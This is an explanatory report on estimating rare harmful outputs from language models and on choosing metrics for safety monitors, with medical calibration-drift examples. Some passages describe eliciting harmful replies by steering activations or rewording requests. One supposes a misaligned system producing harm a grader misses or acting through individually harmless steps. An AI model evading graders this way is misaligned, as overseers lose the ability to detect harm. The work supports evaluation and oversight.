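Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a model's replies instead of its inputs. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

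An altered model can miss some kinds of failure. Suppose a model fails in one way with probability 10⁻⁶ and in another with probability 9 × 10⁻⁶, and the altered model makes only the first kind of failure common. Nearly every run will then give an estimate of about 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the true value, and the agreement between runs could make the estimate seem reliable. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage, and looks for an altered model that makes every route to the failure more likely by a similar factor.

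*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only the original model. The method pauses the model several times while it writes many replies. At each pause, it groups similar unfinished replies, copies some from the rare groups and drops some from the common ones. It adjusts the replies' weights so that the final estimate is unbiased.

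On one story prompt, a small model wrote toxic text in 13 of about a million samples, a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Averaged over 40 runs, estimates from the three best versions of the new method were within 1% to 4% of this value, while those from two earlier methods, including the one from Angell and colleagues, were off by 10% and 35%. These differences could easily be due to chance, because the standard deviation between runs was larger than the probability itself and the reference value rests on only 13 hits. On this prompt, the best version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and both earlier methods were less efficient than ordinary sampling.

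The new method had a clearer advantage when Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxic text after sampling. On another prompt, the wider definition raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Estimates that reused the earlier methods' samples were about 60% too low, because those methods had concentrated on text that met the old definition. The new method's estimates were off by 1% to 14%. A team that expects to revise its definition of harm therefore has good reason to sample from the original model.

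### What the estimates depend on

Most of these methods need token probabilities or the model's weights, which an outside evaluator often can't get. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) offers a partial workaround. Showing 99.999% reliability by the rule of three would take 300,000 tests without a failure. But failures tend to concentrate in certain parts of the input space, so an evaluator can test those parts more heavily and reweight the results. The evaluator needs to know how common each kind of input is, but not the probability the model gave each output.

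Someone also has to define the bad output precisely enough for a program to recognise it. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system could produce harm that a grading model does not detect. They tested only single replies from models without long reasoning, so their results may not apply to agents that do harm through a series of individually harmless steps.

Finally, future queries have to resemble the sampled ones, because small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of failure. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, the estimated probability of a harmful reply often changed by several powers of ten. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about 10⁻⁷ to 0.28.

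They could still use a sample of 30% to forecast the worst cases among unseen requests. But they split the reworded requests at random, so most of the original requests probably had versions on both sides of the split. The test therefore covered new wordings more than new subjects. Jones and colleagues did not test distribution shift at all. They hope that past traffic will often be representative, but note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

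Extrapolation can fail even without a shift if the sample misses a sudden jump in risk. Suppose one query in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes a model misbehave every time, while all other queries have tiny elicitation probabilities. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of not containing the phrase. The sample's ten highest elicitation probabilities could lie on a straight line and give a very low forecast for 100,000 queries, although about ten of those would trigger the failure. The rule of three would be less precise but correct, since zero failures in 1,000 tests is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%.

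## Which metrics should a safety monitor report?

A safety monitor reports the same metrics every week or month, usually calculated from a limited number of new labels. Someone uses these metrics to decide whether to leave the system running. The choice of metrics depends on which failures matter most, how many labels the operator can obtain and who will read the results.

### Five metrics compared

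All the metrics in this table need correct labels for a random sample of current traffic. The standard errors are for 200 labeled cases from model B, which is right 80% of the time at 99% confidence. The last row assumes the model passes a fifth of its cases to a person.

| Metric | What it detects | Access needed besides labels | Easy for outsiders to read? | Standard error | How someone could game it |
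|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | More wrong answers overall | The answers | Very | 0.028 | Test on easier cases or on more of the common class |
| NLL | Wrong answers and misplaced confidence, above all confident errors | Probability of the correct answer | No | 0.130 | Raise the probability floor, or discard the worst cases as labelling errors |
| Brier score | The same, with less weight on extreme errors | Probabilities of all classes | Not very | 0.028 | Ignore a rare class, which costs almost nothing |
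| Signed calibration gap | Average overconfidence or underconfidence | Confidence in each answer | Fairly | 0.028 | Let errors in opposite directions cancel |
| Error rate on accepted answers | Whether wrong answers have low confidence | Any score that ranks the answers | Fairly | 0.032 | Choose the share of refusals after seeing the results |

With the same 200 labels, an operator can distinguish models A and B by NLL or the signed gap, but no number of labels would distinguish them by accuracy. The Brier score gives only weak evidence at 200 labels, because the two models' scores differ by 0.036, or 1.1 standard errors of the difference. An operator would need about 1,600 labels to distinguish them by Brier score as clearly as by NLL with 200.

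Most of the tricks in the last column require someone to make a choice after seeing the results. An operator can prevent that by setting the probability floor, the share of refusals and the rule for correcting labels in advance.

### What researchers report now

Flores, Schiff and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to survey how 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences evaluated binary classifiers. Accuracy was the most common metric at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. More than half of the papers there used it. At CHIL, a conference on machine learning for health, AUC-ROC was more common. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score, and fewer than 5% used log loss.

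The language model probably misread some papers, but those mistakes are unlikely to explain a difference this large. Most networks minimise log loss in training, so many of these researchers already had code to compute it but didn't report it.

Some fields seem to ignore calibration. Lehmann and colleagues searched 152 papers that introduced large pretrained models for satellite and aerial images. None reported ECE, a Brier score or a plot of accuracy against confidence. Where the word "calibration" appeared, it referred to sensor calibration. Two benchmarks built to test such models under shift also reported only accuracy.

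### What medical guidance recommends

Medical researchers have more detailed advice. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, assessed 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. They recommend that every study report four results:

- AUC-ROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk.
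- A smoothed calibration plot, which shows the observed frequency of the outcome at each predicted risk.
- A measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, over the range of thresholds that doctors consider reasonable.
- A plot of the predicted risks, shown separately for patients with and without the outcome.

They warn against accuracy because it is improper at most thresholds that doctors use. Suppose a woman has a 20% risk of a malignant tumour, and her surgeon performs a more extensive operation on anyone whose risk is above 10%. A correct forecast of 20% leads to that operation, which accuracy counts as a mistake in the 80% of such cases where the tumour is benign. A forecast of 5% would count as correct in those same cases, so accuracy rewards the model for understating the risk. This can't happen at a threshold of 50%, which is the case Gneiting and Raftery had in mind when they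 called the zero-one score proper.

The same thing happened with real patients. ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, had an AUC-ROC of 0.91 among 894 women, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Recalibration raised the estimates and improved every strictly proper score. Accuracy at the 10% threshold fell markedly, because more women with benign tumours now had estimates above it. The recalibrated model also missed fewer malignant tumours, which matters much more to a surgeon who chose that threshold.

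Van Calster and colleagues consider log loss and the Brier score useful for comparing models on the same data. They leave both out of their core set of metrics because the values are hard to interpret and combine calibration with ranking ability, which are more informative separately.

Software can compare negative log-likelihood (NLL) with a limit every night, whereas a person has to look at a calibration plot. This advantage matters more in a monitor than in a published study. NLL could therefore trigger the alarm, and the plots could help someone find the cause.

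Early guidance recommended at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer class. If harmful messages make up 2% of traffic, a simple random sample would need 5,000 to 10,000 labeled messages to contain that many.

### Calibration drift in use

Several medical models kept ranking patients well while their probabilities became less accurate. Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals, then tested them on admissions from the next nine years. AUC-ROC stayed at roughly 0.75, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. But kidney injuries fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions, and the models overestimated the risk.

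The neural network deteriorated less than most of the other models. Its overestimates and the random forest's stayed small and stable, while the regression models' grew. The study is therefore good evidence that AUC-ROC can hide drift, but weak evidence that neural networks are especially prone to drift. None of the seven models was in clinical use during the test.

EuroSCORE, a risk model for heart surgery, drifted much further. In British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, so the gap between them grew from 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points.

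*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems for 18 to 24 months each while doctors were using them. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. The calibration slope in the table is the multiplier for a model's log-odds that best fits the outcomes. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope of 0.71 means the predictions are too extreme and need a temperature of about 1/0.71, or 1.4.

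| System | AUC-ROC before deployment | Months 0–5 | Month 6 onward | Slope before deployment | Months 0–5 | Month 6 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk from CT and MR images | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

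For the first two systems, the slope had clearly changed within six months, while AUC-ROC had barely moved. A hospital that monitored only AUC-ROC would have noticed the problem months later. For the imaging system, however, AUC-ROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, while the confidence interval for the slope still included 1. A monitor therefore needs to track both the slope and AUC-ROC.

Kopanitsa kept the systems anonymous and described them by task and data, so these results can't show whether deployed neural networks drift in the same way. All four systems also came from one organisation.

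Drift doesn't always lead to worse decisions. Flores, Smith and colleagues point out that a model can support good decisions at one threshold even if it is miscalibrated elsewhere. If doctors treat everyone whose forecast risk is above 10%, they will still treat a patient whose true risk is 45% when the model forecasts 60%, but they will miss a patient whose true risk is 12% when it forecasts 8%. Calibration near the threshold therefore deserves the closest attention.

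### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires providers to plan how they will monitor each system after release, and to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use.

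Neither article mentions calibration or likelihood. The Act leaves the choice of accuracy metrics to the provider, who could presumably declare NLL or a calibration measure as well. Technical standards that support the Act could be more specific.

The EU postponed many of these duties in 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June. The main deadline, for the eight categories of high-risk system in Annex III of the AI Act, was delayed by 16 months to December 2, 2027, according to Mills' *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). These categories include systems that make decisions about jobs and credit. A second deadline, in August 2028, covers high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025,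 updated October 2026) also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028. The harm detector would probably fall outside all eight categories if a private company used it to moderate messages.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a slow loss of calibration might never cause an event that anyone recognises as reportable. In 2021, the FDA and regulators in Canada and Britain published principles of Good Machine Learning Practice that call for monitoring AI devices in use. The principles are advisory and don't specify any metrics. A draft FDA guidance from January 2025 encouraged manufacturers to plan such monitoring. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in use, so it apparently hadn't settled on metrics yet.

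The FDA's reporting rule, its 2021 principles and the two EU articles don't require or recommend measuring calibration or likelihood. A company could therefore comply with all of them and not know that its model's probabilities had become unreliable.

### A monthly report for the harm detector

Suppose the harm detector handles 100,000 messages in a month, after the ban on abusive users and the change in wording, and flags 5,900 of them. Reviewers read all the flagged messages and find 1,000 harmful ones. They also label a random sample of 2,000 of the 94,100 unflagged messages and find 21 harmful ones. Each sampled message represents about 47 unflagged ones, so the detector missed about 988 harmful messages.

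| | At launch | This month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 94.1% | 93.6% to 94.5% |
| Harmful share of messages | 20% | 2.0% | 1.6% to 2.5% |
| Harmful messages missed | 10% | 50% | 38% to 60% |
| Harmless messages flagged | 5% | 5.0% | 4.9% to 5.1% |
| NLL, all messages | 0.197 | 0.146 | 0.13 to 0.16 |
| NLL, adjusted to 20% harmful | 0.197 | 0.47 | 0.39 to 0.54 |
| Signed gap, all messages | 0 | +2.4 points | +2.0 to +2.9 |
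| Signed gap, flagged messages | 0 | +65 points | +64 to +66 |
| Harmful messages missed, older accounts | 10% | 38% | 23% to 52% |
| Harmful messages missed, new accounts | 10% | 76% | 60% to 85% |

The error rates for each class show the problem immediately, even though the detector looks as good as before or better on both accuracy and ordinary NLL. The interval for the rate of missed messages is wide because it is based on only 21 cases, but even its lower end is nearly four times the rate at launch.

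The adjusted NLL removes the effect of the new class balance by weighting the average losses on harmful messages (1.92) and harmless ones (0.11) by their proportions at launch, 0.2 × 1.92 + 0.8 × 0.11. Its values can therefore be compared from month to month. It also has a fixed baseline of 0.50, the score for forecasting 20% for every message at those proportions. The detector's NLL was 61% below this baseline at launch. It is now only about 6% below, and the interval includes no improvement over the baseline.

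The overall signed gap is only 2.4 points because two errors partly cancel. The detector gives flagged messages an 82% probability of harm, but only 17% of them are harmful. It is slightly underconfident about the rest, giving them a 97.4% probability of being harmless when about 99% are. Most of the gap on flagged messages comes from the change in class balance, but someone who reads only that row could think the detector itself had got worse.

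The last two rows help locate the cause. In this example, people who have returned under new accounts send much of the harmful material in the new wording. The sample contained only 10 missed messages from new accounts and 11 from older ones, but the difference between the two groups is large enough to still show up. With ten subgroups instead of two, most would have too few cases to interpret.

The intervals cover only chance variation in the sample. If the new wording also fools some of the reviewers, the true miss rate is higher than the table shows. A second reviewer could label part of the sample independently to check this.

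The table has no row for selective prediction because this detector produces only two scores, so it can't rank messages within the flagged or unflagged group. For a model with more varied scores, the operator should add the error rate on accepted answers at the threshold in use.

### How often to raise an alarm

A monitor that checks often will eventually raise false alarms. Suppose an operator raises an alarm whenever a test finds a change at the usual 5% significance level. With one independent test a month, a stable system has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing ten metrics a month would produce about six false alarms a year on average. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) notes that daily checks at this level would almost certainly produce false alarms within a year.

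The paper proposes a monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. A simple bet against model B shows how this is possible. The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.20/0.01 = 20 after each wrong answer and by 0.80/0.99 = 0.81 after each right one. If the stated confidence of 0.99 is correct, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.99 × 0.81 + 0.01 × 20 = 1. A fair bet has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, so a monitor that raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

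If model B's accuracy is really 80%, the logarithm of the stake grows by 0.429 per answer on average, and the alarm should come after about ten labelled answers. That growth rate equals model B's calibration error in NLL, so likelihood also measures how fast evidence of miscalibration accumulates. This example assumes that the bettor guessed the new accuracy correctly. In practice, a monitor has to spread its bets over many possible changes, which makes it slower.

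The cumulative sum chart, an older method from factory quality control, also adds up evidence after each case, but it resets to zero whenever the total would become negative. It can therefore react quickly to a change after a long stable period, although it will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) adapts such a chart to calibration and tests it on a neural network that recognises vehicles in images.

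Statistical significance alone is a poor reason to act. Van Calster and colleagues note that a test can miss serious miscalibration in a small sample and detect a trivial amount in a very large one. One solution is to set a tolerance in advance and raise an alarm only if the whole interval lies beyond it. If the company tolerates a miss rate of up to 20%, an interval of 38% to 60% leaves little doubt that the rate is too high.

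### From an alarm to an action

Different patterns suggest different repairs:

| Pattern | Probable cause | First action |
|---|---|---|
| The class balance changes, but error rates within each class stay the same | Label shift | Correct the scores for the new balance and check the threshold |
| The signed gap grows, but AUC-ROC stays the same | The probabilities no longer match the outcomes | Recalibrate on recent labels |
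| One class has more errors, and AUC-ROC falls | The network can't interpret the new inputs | Send more cases to people, label new examples and retrain |
| One subgroup gets worse | A change that affects only that group | Label more cases from the group and consider handling it separately |
| Inputs go missing or arrive late | A fault in the data supply | Repair it before changing the model |
| NLL jumps, but the other figures stay the same | A few extreme errors | Read those cases and check their labels |

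*Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends starting with the simplest repair to a clinical model, which is adjusting the intercept and slope of its log-odds, then retraining part or all of it if necessary. Starting there makes sense when the model still ranks cases well, but it wastes time if the model can't recognise the new cases at all.

A hospital can often recalibrate a network without the developer's help, because it needs only the network's predictions and the outcomes. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* describes an intensive-care network that ranked patients well but had calibration slopes between 2.78 and 3.53 on four databases, so its predictions were much too close together. The paper recommends fitting Platt scaling on 6 to 12 months of local admissions, then checking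 the slope, the intercept and the ratio of observed to expected deaths every quarter, and suggests refitting whenever one moves outside a set tolerance. A harm detector would need a much shorter cycle than this, because spammers can change their wording in a week.

Even recalibrating an AI model that is sold as a medical device may count as a change that needs approval. The FDA lets manufacturers describe updates in advance, in a predetermined change control plan, so they don't need a new submission for each one.

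The fifth row matters most when labels arrive late. In Kopanitsa's study, outcomes arrived within one to three days for the deterioration model but took two to eight weeks for the diagnostic one. The systems could detect missing or late inputs immediately. Missing inputs were associated with worse calibration in all four systems, while changes in patient demographics had little association with it. These are correlations over at most two years, so they don't prove that missing inputs caused the drift. But counting missing inputs takes little effort, and a sudden increase is worth investigating whatever the cause of the drift.

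The harm detector shows several of these patterns in the same month. The class balance has changed, the detector misses more harmful messages, and it performs much worse on new accounts than on older ones. Correcting the scores for the new balance would improve the average but leave every missed message undetected. It would be better to have people read more messages from new accounts, use the harmful ones they find as training examples, and recalibrate after retraining. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the detector gives only two scores and a lower threshold would flag every message.

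### Should accuracy stay the headline figure?

Nearly everyone understands accuracy, and outsiders can compute it from a model's answers alone, even when the company hides the model's probabilities. A single wrong label can't change it much. Among very different models, those with better accuracy usually have better NLL, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found, so accuracy is often a reasonable guide to which model to buy.

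Some systems also don't need reliable probabilities. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, a review of AI for antibiotic resistance, accepts that an uncalibrated model can be useful for ranking patients for review, or at a fixed threshold if its sensitivity and specificity were measured on external data. But nobody should choose a threshold by assuming that a score of 0.3 means a 30% risk. The review also advises readers to treat a published AUC-ROC as an upper bound, citing an example in which it fell from above 0.93 to about 0.77 on external data. It adds that performance decays over time, based on the only study it covers that measured drift prospectively. Figures for a fixed threshold therefore need regular updates too.

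However, this argument supports reporting sensitivity and specificity rather than accuracy, which combines them with weights that depend on the class balance. The harm detector's accuracy stayed at 94% while its miss rate rose fivefold. Accuracy also treats every error as equally serious, which few people would accept for a system meant to catch rare harms.

The usual alternative, NLL, would make a poor headline metric. Most readers can't interpret an NLL of 0.47, and ordinary NLL was as misleadingly reassuring as accuracy in this case. But the error rates for each class are as easy to understand as accuracy. For example, "The detector misses half of all harmful messages and flags 5% of harmless ones" describes the failure that the company most needs to know about.

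A safety monitor should therefore report these two error rates first, with their intervals. Accuracy can stay in the report for comparison with older results. The signed gap should appear near the top whenever someone uses the model's confidence to decide which cases a person will check. Adjusted NLL is mainly useful to the engineers who set the alarms. Accuracy is still a sensible main metric for a system whose classes are about equally common and whose errors are about equally serious, such as one that sorts holiday photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes.
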